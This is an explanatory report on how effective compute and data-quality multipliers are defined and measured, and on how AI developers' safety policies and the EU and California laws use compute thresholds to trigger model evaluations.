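# Measuring effective compute when training data quality and composition change

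## What is effective compute, and where does training data enter it?

Effective compute measures how good a model is by the amount of computation an older training recipe would have needed to produce an equally good one. It puts bigger training runs and better training methods on one scale. Researchers use it to track progress in AI, and some developers use it in their rules for when a model needs new safety tests. Better training text can improve a model just as more computation can, but the standard formulas account for the amount of text and not its quality.

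### Training compute and the scaling law

A language model is a large mathematical function that predicts the next token in a text, where a token is a word or piece of a word. Its predictions depend on its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. During training, the model predicts each next token in a body of text called the corpus, and the training procedure changes the parameters slightly to make the true next token more likely. The loss is the average error of these predictions, so a lower loss is better.

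Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that this takes. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, set out the usual approximation. To process one token, the model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many again, which makes six. For N parameters and D training tokens:

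C ≈ 6ND

DeepMind's 2022 model Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so its training compute was about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP.

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts loss from quantities like these. The best-known one comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, the paper that introduced Chinchilla. They trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted this:

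L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain for a perfect predictor, because text is never fully predictable. A/N^α is the extra loss from limited model size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on a limited number of tokens. The exponents α and β set how fast these two terms shrink as N and D grow.

The constants in the original paper were somewhat off because the fitting program stopped too early. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published figure and refitted the formula. They got E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. With Chinchilla's size and token count, the model-size and data terms are each about 0.08, while E is about 1.82, so most of the loss would remain however much the model and dataset grew.

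With a fixed amount of training compute, training a larger model means using fewer tokens. The split between model size and token count that gives the lowest loss is called compute-optimal, and under the refitted formula it is around 20 tokens per parameter.

Data therefore enters the law in two places. One is D, where a token of spam and a token of a chemistry textbook count the same. The other is the five constants, which come from runs on a particular corpus and would be different for another corpus. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) notes that, for a budget of 5.76e23 FLOP, Hoffmann and colleagues' results imply a best model size of 40 billion parameters on one web corpus, MassiveWeb, and 73 billion on another, C4. Some of that gap probably comes from differences in method, because the 40 billion figure comes from the fit that Besiroglu and colleagues later corrected.

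### Effective compute and the data multiplier

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) gives an early definition of effective compute. Hernandez and Brown asked how much compute it would have taken to reach 2018 performance by scaling up the models of 2012, with more parameters, more data and some tuning, but no new ideas. Over those years, the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold, and the best image recognition methods came to need about 25 times less compute for the same result. Multiplying the two figures, they estimated that effective compute rose 7.5-million-fold.

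On a graph of performance against training compute, each training recipe gives a rising curve. A newsletter post from the research group Epoch AI describes an improvement, such as data filtering, as a shift of the whole curve to the left. A horizontal line at a given level of performance crosses each curve at the amount of compute that recipe needs to reach it, and the ratio of the two amounts is the gain.

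Suppose that a model trained on an old corpus needs 1e21 FLOP to reach a certain score, and the same kind of model trained on a new corpus needs 2.5e20. The ratio is 4. When only the data has changed, this ratio is the data multiplier:

data multiplier = compute needed on the old corpus / compute needed on the new corpus

Effective compute is the multiplier times the training compute actually spent, so a run of 1e21 FLOP on the new corpus counts as 4e21.

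*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) calls the same ratio "compute-equivalent gain" and applies it to many kinds of improvement, including cleaner data for fine-tuning (further training of a finished model). Studies of progress over time have often counted better data as part of a larger total. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, and it lists data quality among the improvements that make training more efficient. The essay *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* argues that if "algorithmic progress" means all progress not explained by compute, then much of it is really progress in data, which deserves its own term.

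Under the scaling law, a multiplier of 4 would be exactly right if each token of the new corpus were equivalent to four old ones, so that the last term became B/(4D)^β. A model trained on D new tokens would then reach the same loss as a model of the same size trained on 4D old tokens, which takes four times as much compute. This holds at every size, so the multiplier is always 4. With the refitted constants, the best use of 1e21 FLOP on the old corpus is a model of about 2.8 billion parameters trained on 60 billion tokens. The same model would reach the same loss on 15 billion new tokens, using 2.5e20 FLOP. This is fewer tokens per parameter, which agrees with a result from Bi and colleagues, cited by Besiroglu and colleagues, that the best ratio of tokens to parameters is lower on higher-quality data.

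### Four ways to change the data

Filtering removes documents judged to be low-quality or unwanted. FineWeb is a very large corpus of English web pages, and FineWeb-Edu is the part of it that a classifier rated as educational. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) compares the two with the architecture and training recipe held fixed. The fitted curves imply that training on FineWeb takes about 1.5 to 1.6 times as much compute as training on FineWeb-Edu to reach GPT-3's benchmark scores, so the filter has a data multiplier of that size.

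Deduplication removes repeated or nearly repeated documents, such as one news-agency story copied across hundreds of sites. Developers usually do it together with filtering, but the two are separable. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) deduplicated a web crawl and applied simple rule-based filters, but left out quality filters to keep the text diverse.

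The data mixture is the share of training text that comes from each source or subject. Code makes up 14.6% of the training tokens in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026). Doubling that share and reducing the share of web pages to match would change the mixture, even if the text of each document stayed the same.

Synthetic data is text that a model has written or rewritten. Nvidia's Nemotron-CC-HQ corpus, for example, contains web text that a model has rephrased. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) cites Nvidia's own comparison of models with 8 billion parameters, each trained on a trillion tokens. The average score over ten tasks was 60.1 with Nemotron-CC-HQ, 57.0 with a filtered web corpus called DCLM, and 53.2 with FineWeb-Edu. Each run used the same training compute, about 4.8e22 FLOP, so the corpus accounts for the gap. Converting the seven-point gap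 between Nemotron-CC-HQ and FineWeb-Edu into a compute multiplier would require measuring how much more compute a model trained on FineWeb-Edu needs to close it. That multiplier would not isolate the effect of rewriting, because the corpora also differ in their filtering.

### What a single multiplier assumes

The step from "4 times less compute at this score" to "a 1e21 run counts as 4e21" assumes that the two curves are parallel when compute is on a logarithmic axis. The imaginary corpus above meets this condition by construction, but a real corpus may not, and its multiplier may then grow or shrink with the size of the run. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, lists this among the limits of effective compute but still treats the concept as useful and builds on it.

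A multiplier also needs an agreed baseline, because it is a ratio and a poor starting point makes it larger. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* gives an example. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy used fewer than 30 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu to match the accuracy of GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model, on the HellaSwag benchmark. GPT-2 XL probably used about 100 billion tokens, which suggests a gain of three to four times. But its developers had probably passed over a small corpus many times, and models learn less from repeated text than from fresh text. Part of the apparent gain from better data therefore comes from repeating less text, and the essay suggests that the advantage per token would be much smaller in a fair comparison.

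Models trained on different corpora need to be compared on the same measure of performance, either loss on the same held-out text or a benchmark score. Loss on each model's own training corpus is unsuitable because some corpora are more predictable than others. A model trained only on boilerplate would have a very low loss and be useless. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, a 2026 essay on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, reports an experiment that used the average of ten benchmarks for this reason, although this made the results noisier. The choice of benchmark also matters. FineWeb-Edu, for example, may simply be closer than most web text to what HellaSwag tests.

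There are two ways to count effective compute for a model trained on far more tokens than is compute-optimal. Developers make such models on purpose because a small model is cheaper to run, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the 20-to-1 ratio is best only for minimising loss on a fixed training budget. Suppose a model of half a billion parameters is trained on 333 billion tokens of the imaginary better corpus, which again takes 1e21 FLOP. The first method multiplies that by the data multiplier from compute-optimal runs, which gives 4e21. The second method finds the compute-optimal run on the old corpus that would reach the same loss. By the refitted formula, that run takes only about 6e20 FLOP, less than the compute actually used, because the model's small size now accounts for most of its avoidable loss and better text doesn't reduce that part. By the second method,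 switching from the old corpus to the better one multiplies this model's effective compute by about 1.7, compared with 4 for a compute-optimal model.

Matching on performance is closer to the definition of effective compute, but multiplying is more convenient because it doesn't require testing the finished model. For this model the two results differ by more than a factor of six, so an effective-compute figure for a heavily overtrained model means little unless it comes with the method used to calculate it.

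### Forecast and measured multipliers

A data multiplier can come from before a training run or after it, and the two kinds of number deserve different amounts of trust.

A forecast multiplier is an estimate made before the full run. Typically, a developer trains small models on the old and new corpora, fits a curve to each set of results, and extends both curves to the planned size. If the estimated multiplier is 4, the developer records a planned run of 1e21 FLOP as 4e21 FLOP of effective compute. A measured multiplier is calculated from the full-run model's performance, either after training or at checkpoints, which are copies saved during training. If the finished model's score matches the old corpus's curve at 8e21 FLOP, the measured multiplier is 8.

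One version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* defined effective compute by measured performance. A K-fold increase meant that performance on relevant tasks improved as much as it would if the baseline model's training compute were multiplied by K. Anthropic planned to track this during training by measuring performance on a weighted set of datasets in areas such as coding and science, and called the method an open research question.

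Forecasting is hard even when the data stays the same. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tests the Chinchilla formula on the original Chinchilla data. The formula described the runs well when fitted to all of them, but did worse when fitted to the smaller runs and used to predict the larger ones. Its prediction errors grew as the gap in compute widened. Forecasting a multiplier requires two such predictions, one for each corpus.

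Measurement still involves some extrapolation. The new model's performance is observed, but the baseline curve at 8e21 FLOP is usually extended from smaller runs, because nobody normally uses that much compute to train a model on an outdated corpus just for comparison.

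## Which testing rules depend on compute, and do they count gains from data?

A developer's safety policy usually describes the capabilities that would call for stronger protections, such as the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon, and sets an evaluation trigger, a rule for when the developer must test a model for those capabilities. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, lists twelve companies that have published such policies in its comparison *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

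OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each once had an evaluation trigger that used effective compute, but all three have since replaced the documents that contained them. Compute is now a trigger mainly in law, where the European Union and California count raw training compute. Triggers based on measured performance include gains from better data, because they depend only on the model's results. Raw training compute leaves those gains out, although the EU does count compute used to generate synthetic data.

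### Anthropic's fourfold rule

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, called for tests at every fourfold increase in effective compute and at least every three months. In October 2024 Anthropic kept the factor of four but lengthened the interval to six months, because the shorter interval had led teams to test frequently but less thoroughly. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), in force from May 2025 to February 2026, was the last version with this rule.

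Under that version, Anthropic first made a quick preliminary assessment, comparing a model with the last one that had gone through full testing. Full testing was due if the model was "notably more capable", which meant that it met at least one of two conditions:

- Its performance on automated tests in risky domains had improved by the equivalent of a fourfold increase in effective compute.
- Six months' worth of fine-tuning and other ways of drawing out a model's abilities, such as better prompting, had accumulated.

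The company's Responsible Scaling Officer could also order full testing at any time. Otherwise, no further tests were necessary. Small gains added up because each new model was compared with the last fully tested one. If two successive models each doubled effective compute, the second would have reached the factor of four.

Anthropic mentioned FLOP and algorithmic improvements, but not data, in the footnote that defines effective compute. Gains from data still counted, because the definition was based on measured performance, regardless of what had improved it. Suppose the last fully tested model used 1e25 FLOP, and Anthropic then switched to a corpus with a data multiplier of 1.6, about the size of FineWeb-Edu's advantage over FineWeb. The new model would be due for full testing at 2.5e25 FLOP, whereas a developer who counted only operations would wait until 4e25. The gain from data counts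 only if the better data improves results on the datasets the developer tracks.

Better data for fine-tuning fell under the six-month condition. Anthropic said it used calendar time because it had no metric for the effect of these later improvements. An unusually good fine-tuning dataset would therefore not have brought the next test forward unless the officer intervened.

Anthropic also used effective compute to decide when to stop training. If a model needed a stronger security standard that was not yet in place, the company would not train another model of comparable or greater capability, defined as at least 1x the first model's effective compute. It planned to monitor the new model's capabilities during training and pause if they matched the first one's.

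In the same policy, Anthropic estimated how fast effective compute grew across the industry between 2018 and 2024. It multiplied three annual factors to get about 35: 4.2 for training compute, 2.8 for algorithmic efficiency and 3, an informal guess, for improvements after training. The 2.8 comes from Ho and colleagues and matches their eight-month halving time (2^(12/8) ≈ 2.8), so it includes gains from data but doesn't separate them from other gains.

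Without the guess for post-training, growth was about twelvefold a year, so a fourfold increase would take about seven months. By Anthropic's own figures, a developer moving at the average pace would therefore have met the compute condition and the calendar condition at nearly the same time.

### The sixfold safety buffer

Testing at intervals is safe only if a model can't become dangerous between two tests. Anthropic's 2023 policy addressed this with a buffer: the warning tests were supposed to go off while a model would still need at least six times its effective compute to become dangerous. Suppose a model barely passes, so that just over six times its effective compute would make it dangerous. The next test comes after a fourfold increase, when the model is still a factor of about 1.5 below the dangerous level, and training can continue while staff run the tests.

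To set such a warning level, a developer has to know what a model with six times the effective compute could do. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed how well it had followed its first policy, and the review appears on its running page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026). In one domain, staff had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold buffer. They could not make confident predictions with their techniques, so they had relied on "empirical observations and rough predictions". Anthropic judged the risk to be minimal because capabilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale, but said quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

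The October 2024 policy replaced the sixfold buffer with informal estimates of how much a model's test results would improve before the next round of testing. Anthropic explained in the changelog that the science of evaluations was not mature enough to predict the precise buffer with confidence. The policy kept the fourfold rule because that rule required only measuring the current model against a baseline curve, while the buffer required forecasting the results of a model that did not yet exist. A new corpus makes that forecast harder, since the developer must also predict how much the data will help.

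### What replaced the rule in 2026

Anthropic rewrote its whole Responsible Scaling Policy as version 3.0 on 24 February 2026. The latest version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), is effective from 8 July and has no effective-compute trigger. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Between reports, it must publish a separate analysis if it publicly releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. It must also publish one, within 30 days, if it finds that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

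The changelog shows no sign of a return to compute-based testing rules. Version 3.1, in April, clarified the threshold for automated AI research, and version 3.2 gave more power over outside review to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company. Version 3.3, in May, adjusted the rule on separate analyses of individual models. Version 3.4 changed the research threshold again and let each Risk Report describe the company's models as they stood up to 30 days before publication. The three-to-six-month schedule was still in place in October 2026, when Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) mentioned it.

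Anthropic had begun to rely on such judgements before the rewrite. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. It published one for Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 had not reached the policy's threshold for automating research, but acknowledged that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

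The new rule counts gains from data. A model that is significantly more capable needs a new analysis whether the gain came from a better corpus or more compute. Anthropic also no longer has to extend a baseline curve to estimate how much compute an old recipe would have needed. But the rule doesn't give a number for "significantly", so two careful people could disagree about whether the same test results require an analysis.

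Outsiders can do little to settle such a disagreement. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund point out that the new arrangements still rely largely on self-reporting. They also report that Anthropic rewrote the policy partly because reaching a threshold under the old one brought very burdensome obligations, which gave the company an incentive not to declare that it had reached one. The incentive is probably weaker when the consequence is an extra publication, but a loosely worded trigger makes it easier to act on.

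The timing of the duty has changed too. Under version 2.2, a model could become due for full testing during training. The separate analyses in version 3.4 are triggered by public release or by a finding about a model already in internal use.

Version 3.4 still uses effective compute as an illustration. The policy's threshold for automated research includes a doubling of the rate of AI progress, if automation is plausibly a large part of the cause. In Anthropic's example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold in a normal year, for a ninefold "effective scaleup". Doubling that rate fits two years of progress into one, for an 81-fold scaleup (9 × 9).

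The threshold can be met by what Anthropic expects as well as by what it observes. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a November 2026 stock-market filing in which Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, based on expected future models and the overall rate of progress. One day earlier, Anthropic had published its assessment that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself, though it called this uncertain. A forecast can therefore still count toward meeting the threshold under the current policy, but it is a broad forecast about the pace of progress, not an estimate of how one corpus will affect one model.

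### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024) set out an aim, not a firm commitment, to test models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. As a buffer, Google DeepMind also planned early warning tests with a pass mark low enough to show when a model might reach a dangerous level before the next round of testing. This buffer requires the same kind of prediction that Anthropic later found it could not make with confidence.

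A footnote in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* defines effective compute as a measure of performance that uses scaling laws to combine model size, dataset size, algorithmic progress and compute in one number. As a rough guide, a sixfold increase corresponds to a model about 2 to 2.5 times as large. This is close to what compute-optimal training would give, because if model size and token count grow in equal proportion, each grows by the square root of six, or about 2.4.

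This list includes dataset size but not data quality. A cleaner corpus with the same number of tokens would change the result only if staff counted the cleaning as algorithmic progress and estimated the size of the gain. Google DeepMind's wording allows either a forecast or a measured multiplier, while Anthropic's definition was based on performance and so required a measurement.

Google DeepMind dropped the numbers in February 2025. In version 2 of its framework, it said it intended to test its most powerful models regularly, along with any model that might show an exceptional jump in capability. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter post, describes the main addition in version 3.1, released in April 2026, as a lower tier of "Tracked Capability Levels". These trigger an assessment when a risk becomes significant but is still below the critical level.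 Both tiers describe what a model can do, so an improvement from data counts once the tests detect it.

OpenAI had the shortest compute interval of the three. In the December 2023 beta of its Preparedness Framework, it planned to test as often as needed to catch any non-trivial change in capability, including whenever effective compute more than doubled or after a major algorithmic breakthrough. If effective compute grew a hundredfold, OpenAI's factor of two would trigger six rounds of tests, Anthropic's factor of four would trigger three, and Google DeepMind's factor of six would trigger two. This comparison is approximate because the companies may not have measured effective compute in the same way.

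OpenAI's second version, from April 2025, has no such factor. It applies to any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold that existing safeguards don't cover. OpenAI's examples include small updates and distilled models (models trained on the outputs of a larger one) with unexpectedly strong capabilities. In those cases, a model can improve a great deal with little additional training compute, for example through better data.

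### Laws that count raw operations

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a post on the law-firm blog Technology's Legal Edge, explains that a model belongs in this category if it has "high-impact capabilities" or if the Commission designates it. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, though the developer may contest the presumption.

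Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks when a model meets this threshold or when they expect it to, according to *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, an article on the trade news site PPC Land. Raw compute is easy to forecast because developers choose the model size and the number of tokens before training. For example, training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the threshold. If the corpus had a data multiplier of 4, an older recipe would need 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match the model, but the legal figure would still be 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

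Data quality can matter in the EU through decisions by the Commission. The Commission may designate a model below the 10²⁵ threshold, and the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act include "the quality or size of the data set" as well as benchmark results. It may also change the threshold in response to developments such as algorithmic improvements. Both options are slower than the 10²⁵ rule, which applies automatically, because officials must first notice the need and make a decision.

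Two smaller thresholds also use raw compute. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives 10²³ FLOP as a sign that a model is general-purpose, provided that it can generate language, images or video. The Commission describes this as typical for a model with one billion parameters trained on a large dataset, which by the 6ND formula means about 17 trillion tokens. As a guide, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties when the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. A company that greatly improved an open model with a small amount of excellent data would stay below that threshold.

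The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, offers a voluntary way to comply with these duties. Signatories run lighter tests between full assessments. They choose the trigger points for these tests and may define them by time, training compute or stage of development. The Code therefore allows an effective-compute trigger but doesn't require one. In most cases, signatories also update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* gives August 2026 as the start of the Commission's full enforcement powers, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

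California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, has a higher threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes. The law also covers developers who have started training and intend to use that much compute, so a forecast is enough here as well. Covered developers must publish a report when they release a new frontier model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. SB 53 has no multiplier for better data, but it requires California's Department of Technology to review the definitions and recommend changes every year, starting by January 2027.

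### Compute spent on synthetic data

The EU counts the compute used to generate synthetic data toward cumulative training compute. Recital 111 of the AI Act lists synthetic data generation alongside pretraining and fine-tuning, and PPC Land reports that the Commission's guidelines take the same approach. California's definition does not explicitly mention synthetic data.

The addition is often small. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, since it involves no training. Generating a trillion tokens with a 70-billion-parameter model therefore takes about 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP, excluding the compute used to process prompts. Adding this to the 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP run above raises the total by less than 2%, and the model trained in that run stays under the threshold.

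The EU total includes the compute used to generate synthetic text, which may have little to do with the text's value for training. A trillion useless synthetic tokens would add as much to the total as a trillion excellent ones from the same model. Under Anthropic's old definition, what mattered was the text's effect on performance, not the compute used to generate it.

The EU has a related rule for distillation. Technology's Legal Edge explains that the original model's compute counts as well as the distillation's, so a small model made from a large one can still fall under the Act.

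The table sets the company triggers beside the two legal thresholds.

| Rule | Quantity | Forecast or measured | Calendar backstop | Are data gains counted? | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 beta | More than 2x effective compute | Not specified | No fixed interval | Depends on the method of measurement | Replaced in April 2025 |
| Google DeepMind, version 1.0 | 6x effective compute | Either | Three months of fine-tuning | Only as part of algorithmic progress | Replaced; version 3.1 dates from April 2026 |
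| Anthropic, version 2.2 | 4x effective compute | Measured | Six months of post-training improvements | Yes, if they improve results on the chosen tests | Replaced in February 2026 |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | "Significantly more capable" | Judged from the model itself | Risk Report every three to six months | Yes, if Anthropic judges them significant | In force |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP, including synthetic data generation | Either | None in the threshold; six-monthly updates under the Code | No, except through designation | In force |
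| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | Either | None in the threshold; quarterly summaries from large developers | No | In effect since January 2026 |

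## How is a data multiplier measured after training, and how large has it been?

Researchers measure a data multiplier by training the same kind of model on two corpora and comparing how much compute it takes to reach the same score with each. Published results range from about 1.5, for one round of filtering or deduplication, to 12, for six years of improvement in public web corpora. These figures depend on how the researchers tuned the runs, fitted the curves and chose the tests.

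### The data-swap experiment

Researchers measure a data multiplier by changing the training text and keeping everything else the same. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), by researchers at Apple, is one of the fullest public examples. It compares 11 datasets, with 53 models trained on each.

The architecture, tests, tokenizer (which cuts text into tokens) and optimizer (the rule for updating the parameters) have to be the same for every corpus. If the model trained on the new corpus also has a newer architecture, the ratio will include the architecture's gain as well as the data's.

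A multiplier compares two curves, so each corpus needs training runs at several compute budgets. The Apple researchers trained models of 50 million to 6.6 billion parameters on 1.1 billion to 152 billion tokens, with budgets from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP. This also let them estimate the best model size for each budget and compare compute-optimal runs. The best ratio was about 10 to 12 tokens per parameter with every filter they used, so they found no sign that better text lowers this ratio.

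The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, needs tuning because training details can shift scores about as much as a change of corpus. *Physics of Language Models* reports that a standard model with 8 billion parameters scored 2.5 points higher than Nvidia's own model trained on the same data with the same budget. Nvidia measured a gap of only about three points between the corpora Nemotron-CC-HQ and DCLM.

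It isn't obvious whether to retune the training recipe for each corpus. *open-sci-ref-0.01* (Nezhurina, Franke and colleagues, 2025), a family of open models built for comparing corpora, uses one recipe for every corpus. The developers tuned it on C4 and FineWeb-Edu, and they acknowledge in a 2026 update that it may suit those two corpora better than others. Retuning for each corpus would remove that bias but would favour whichever corpus got the most tuning effort.

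The next step is to fit the curves. Benchmark accuracy is awkward to fit directly, since small models often score no better than chance. The Apple researchers therefore worked in two stages. They measured how well each model predicted the text of the correct answers, in bits per byte, and fitted a scaling law of the Chinchilla form to that loss, L_i, for each benchmark i. Then they fitted an S-shaped curve that converts this loss into accuracy:

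accuracy_i = c₁ / (1 + e^(−k(L_i − L₀))) + c₂

The constants c₁, c₂, k and L₀ set the curve's height, floor, steepness and midpoint. Together the two formulas predict accuracy for any model size and token count, and averaging over ten benchmarks gives one curve per corpus. To get the multiplier, the researchers divided the accuracy range into narrow bands. For each band, they computed the ratio of the compute needed on the old corpus to the compute needed on the new one. They then averaged these ratios across the bands, which hides any change in the multiplier with scale.

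The error bars come from refitting the curves 4,000 times, each time on a random sample of the runs drawn with replacement. The spread of the refitted curves shows how much the answer depends on the particular runs used. It doesn't account for a mistake that all the runs share, such as a learning rate that suits one corpus better than another.

They also trained ten models that differed only in their random starting values and the order of the data. The ten-benchmark average varied with a standard deviation of 0.24 points. Scores rise slowly with compute, so even this small variation matters. For a 7-billion-parameter model trained on text chosen by DCLM's filter, ten times as many tokens raised the average from 61.0 to 64.8. At that rate, raising the average by 0.24 points would take about 16% more compute.

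### Why training loss can't settle the comparison

Each model's loss on its own corpus depends on how predictable the text is. The fits in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* put E, the loss that would remain for a perfect predictor, at about 1.69 for Nemotron-CC, an unfiltered pool of text, and about 1.29 for the 3% of that pool that the researchers' filter ranked highest. Even with perfect models, the loss would therefore be about 0.4 lower on the filtered text. For comparison, making Chinchilla infinitely large and training it on unlimited text would lower its loss by only about 0.16.

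Testing every model on the same text avoids this problem, but favours models trained on a corpus that resembles that text. Loss on a model's own corpus still works for comparing models trained on the same corpus, and the researchers used it to find the best model size for each compute budget.

### Six years of web corpora

In their September 2026 essay *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han applied the data-swap method to one open model recipe and one public corpus for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, with changes to the optimizer, the learning-rate schedule and parts of the architecture. The corpora ranged from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked and upvoted, to UltraFineWeb, which is far larger and uses much more sophisticated filtering.

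They trained combinations of these at five budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP, using the same tokenizer and at least three random seeds for each point on the scaling curves. To set the peak learning rate, they tested a range of values at five combinations of model size and token count, then fitted a formula to cover the rest, except for OLMo-2, whose developers had published settings for small models. They scored each model by its average on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple choice.

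At 10¹⁹ FLOP, changing from the 2019 corpus to the 2025 corpus had a multiplier of 12.0, so training on the new corpus took only about 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to match the score that the old one reached at 10¹⁹. Changing from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe had a multiplier of 3.7. Patel and Han describe the gain from data as 3.24 times the gain from recipes, which is 12.0 divided by 3.7. The ratio is smaller when the gains are measured in doublings of effective compute, with about 3.6 doublings from data and 1.9 from recipes.

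Repeated text probably doesn't explain the result, though it may explain Karpathy's comparison with GPT-2 XL. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10¹⁹ FLOP uses about 5.8 billion tokens, so even OpenWebText was large enough to train on without repeating any text.

Patel and Han are open about the limits of the experiment:

- Their largest budget is a millionth of the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, and they think data quality might matter less for larger models.
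- The learning rate was the only setting they tuned with care, so they expect the real uncertainty about recipes to exceed their error bars.
- Another choice of recipe or corpus for a given year would change the numbers. So would other benchmarks: the Pile, a corpus built for variety, did worse than OpenWebText on OLMES.
- Most of the corpora are selections from the same web crawl, so the results don't cover new sources, expert-written text or methods of generating synthetic data.

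They also argue that model research was valuable mainly because it made very large runs possible, for example by preventing unstable training. A multiplier measured in small runs can't capture this benefit.

Updating both the recipe and the corpus gave a gain of 1.57-fold a year, well below the 2.8-fold that Ho and colleagues estimated from published models. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of about tenfold a year, with an 80% range from twofold to 50-fold, but that estimate includes post-training.

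Another, much less direct way to estimate the contribution of data is by subtraction. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the gains from specific innovations with the 22,000-fold total that Ho and colleagues' rate implies. The remaining factor of 6.5 could come from data selection, but also from better tokenizers, many small innovations or errors in the fitted exponents.

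### Why 12.0 times 3.7 did not make 44

Patel and Han measured the joint effect of changing the corpus and recipe directly. Their gain of 1.57-fold a year compounds to about 15-fold over six years (1.57⁶), not much more than the 12.0-fold gain from the 2025 corpus alone. If that gain and the 3.7-fold gain from the 2025 recipe multiplied, the total would be about 44-fold, roughly three times what they measured.

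Noise is unlikely to account for the whole gap. The joint gain ranges from about 11 to 20 within one standard deviation, while multiplying the low ends of the two separate ranges gives 26. If the errors were independent, the gap would be about 2.4 standard deviations.

The gains from a better recipe and a cleaner corpus may overlap, because both can partly fix the same weakness. For example, when Patel and Han trained their version of the GPT-3 recipe on the Pile, training became unstable. Later recipes include features that stabilize training, and these may help less on a cleaner corpus.

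Scale may also contribute. Matching the 2019 score at 10¹⁹ FLOP took a run of about 2.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP with only the new recipe, and one of about 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP with the new corpus as well. If some improvements in the recipe help only in larger runs, they would have added less in the smaller of these two. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* shows that measured algorithmic gains depend strongly on the amount of compute and the choice of reference model.

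Another of Patel and Han's results seems to be evidence against this. They trained all 49 combinations of recipe and corpus at 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP and predicted each OLMES score by adding one number for the recipe and one for the corpus. This explained 88% of the variance, and they concluded that gains from the recipe and gains from the corpus were mostly independent.

The two results are compatible. Adding scores is equivalent to multiplying compute gains only if all the curves are straight and parallel when compute is on a logarithmic axis. The unexplained 12% of the variance also allows sizeable errors, because the typical error is √0.12, or about 35% of the spread in scores. Part of that error is noise, since each combination had only one seed.

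A small error in the predicted score can change the compute multiplier by a large factor. For example, if ten times as much compute adds ten points and the 2025 pair scores five points less than the additive formula predicts, its multiplier drops from 44 to about 14.

A developer who multiplies separately measured gains may overstate effective compute, in this case by a factor of three. If the developer has to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, an error that large covers most of the gap between two tests, though it would make the next test early. Anthropic also multiplied separate annual factors to estimate industry growth, so its estimate could be too high for the same reason.

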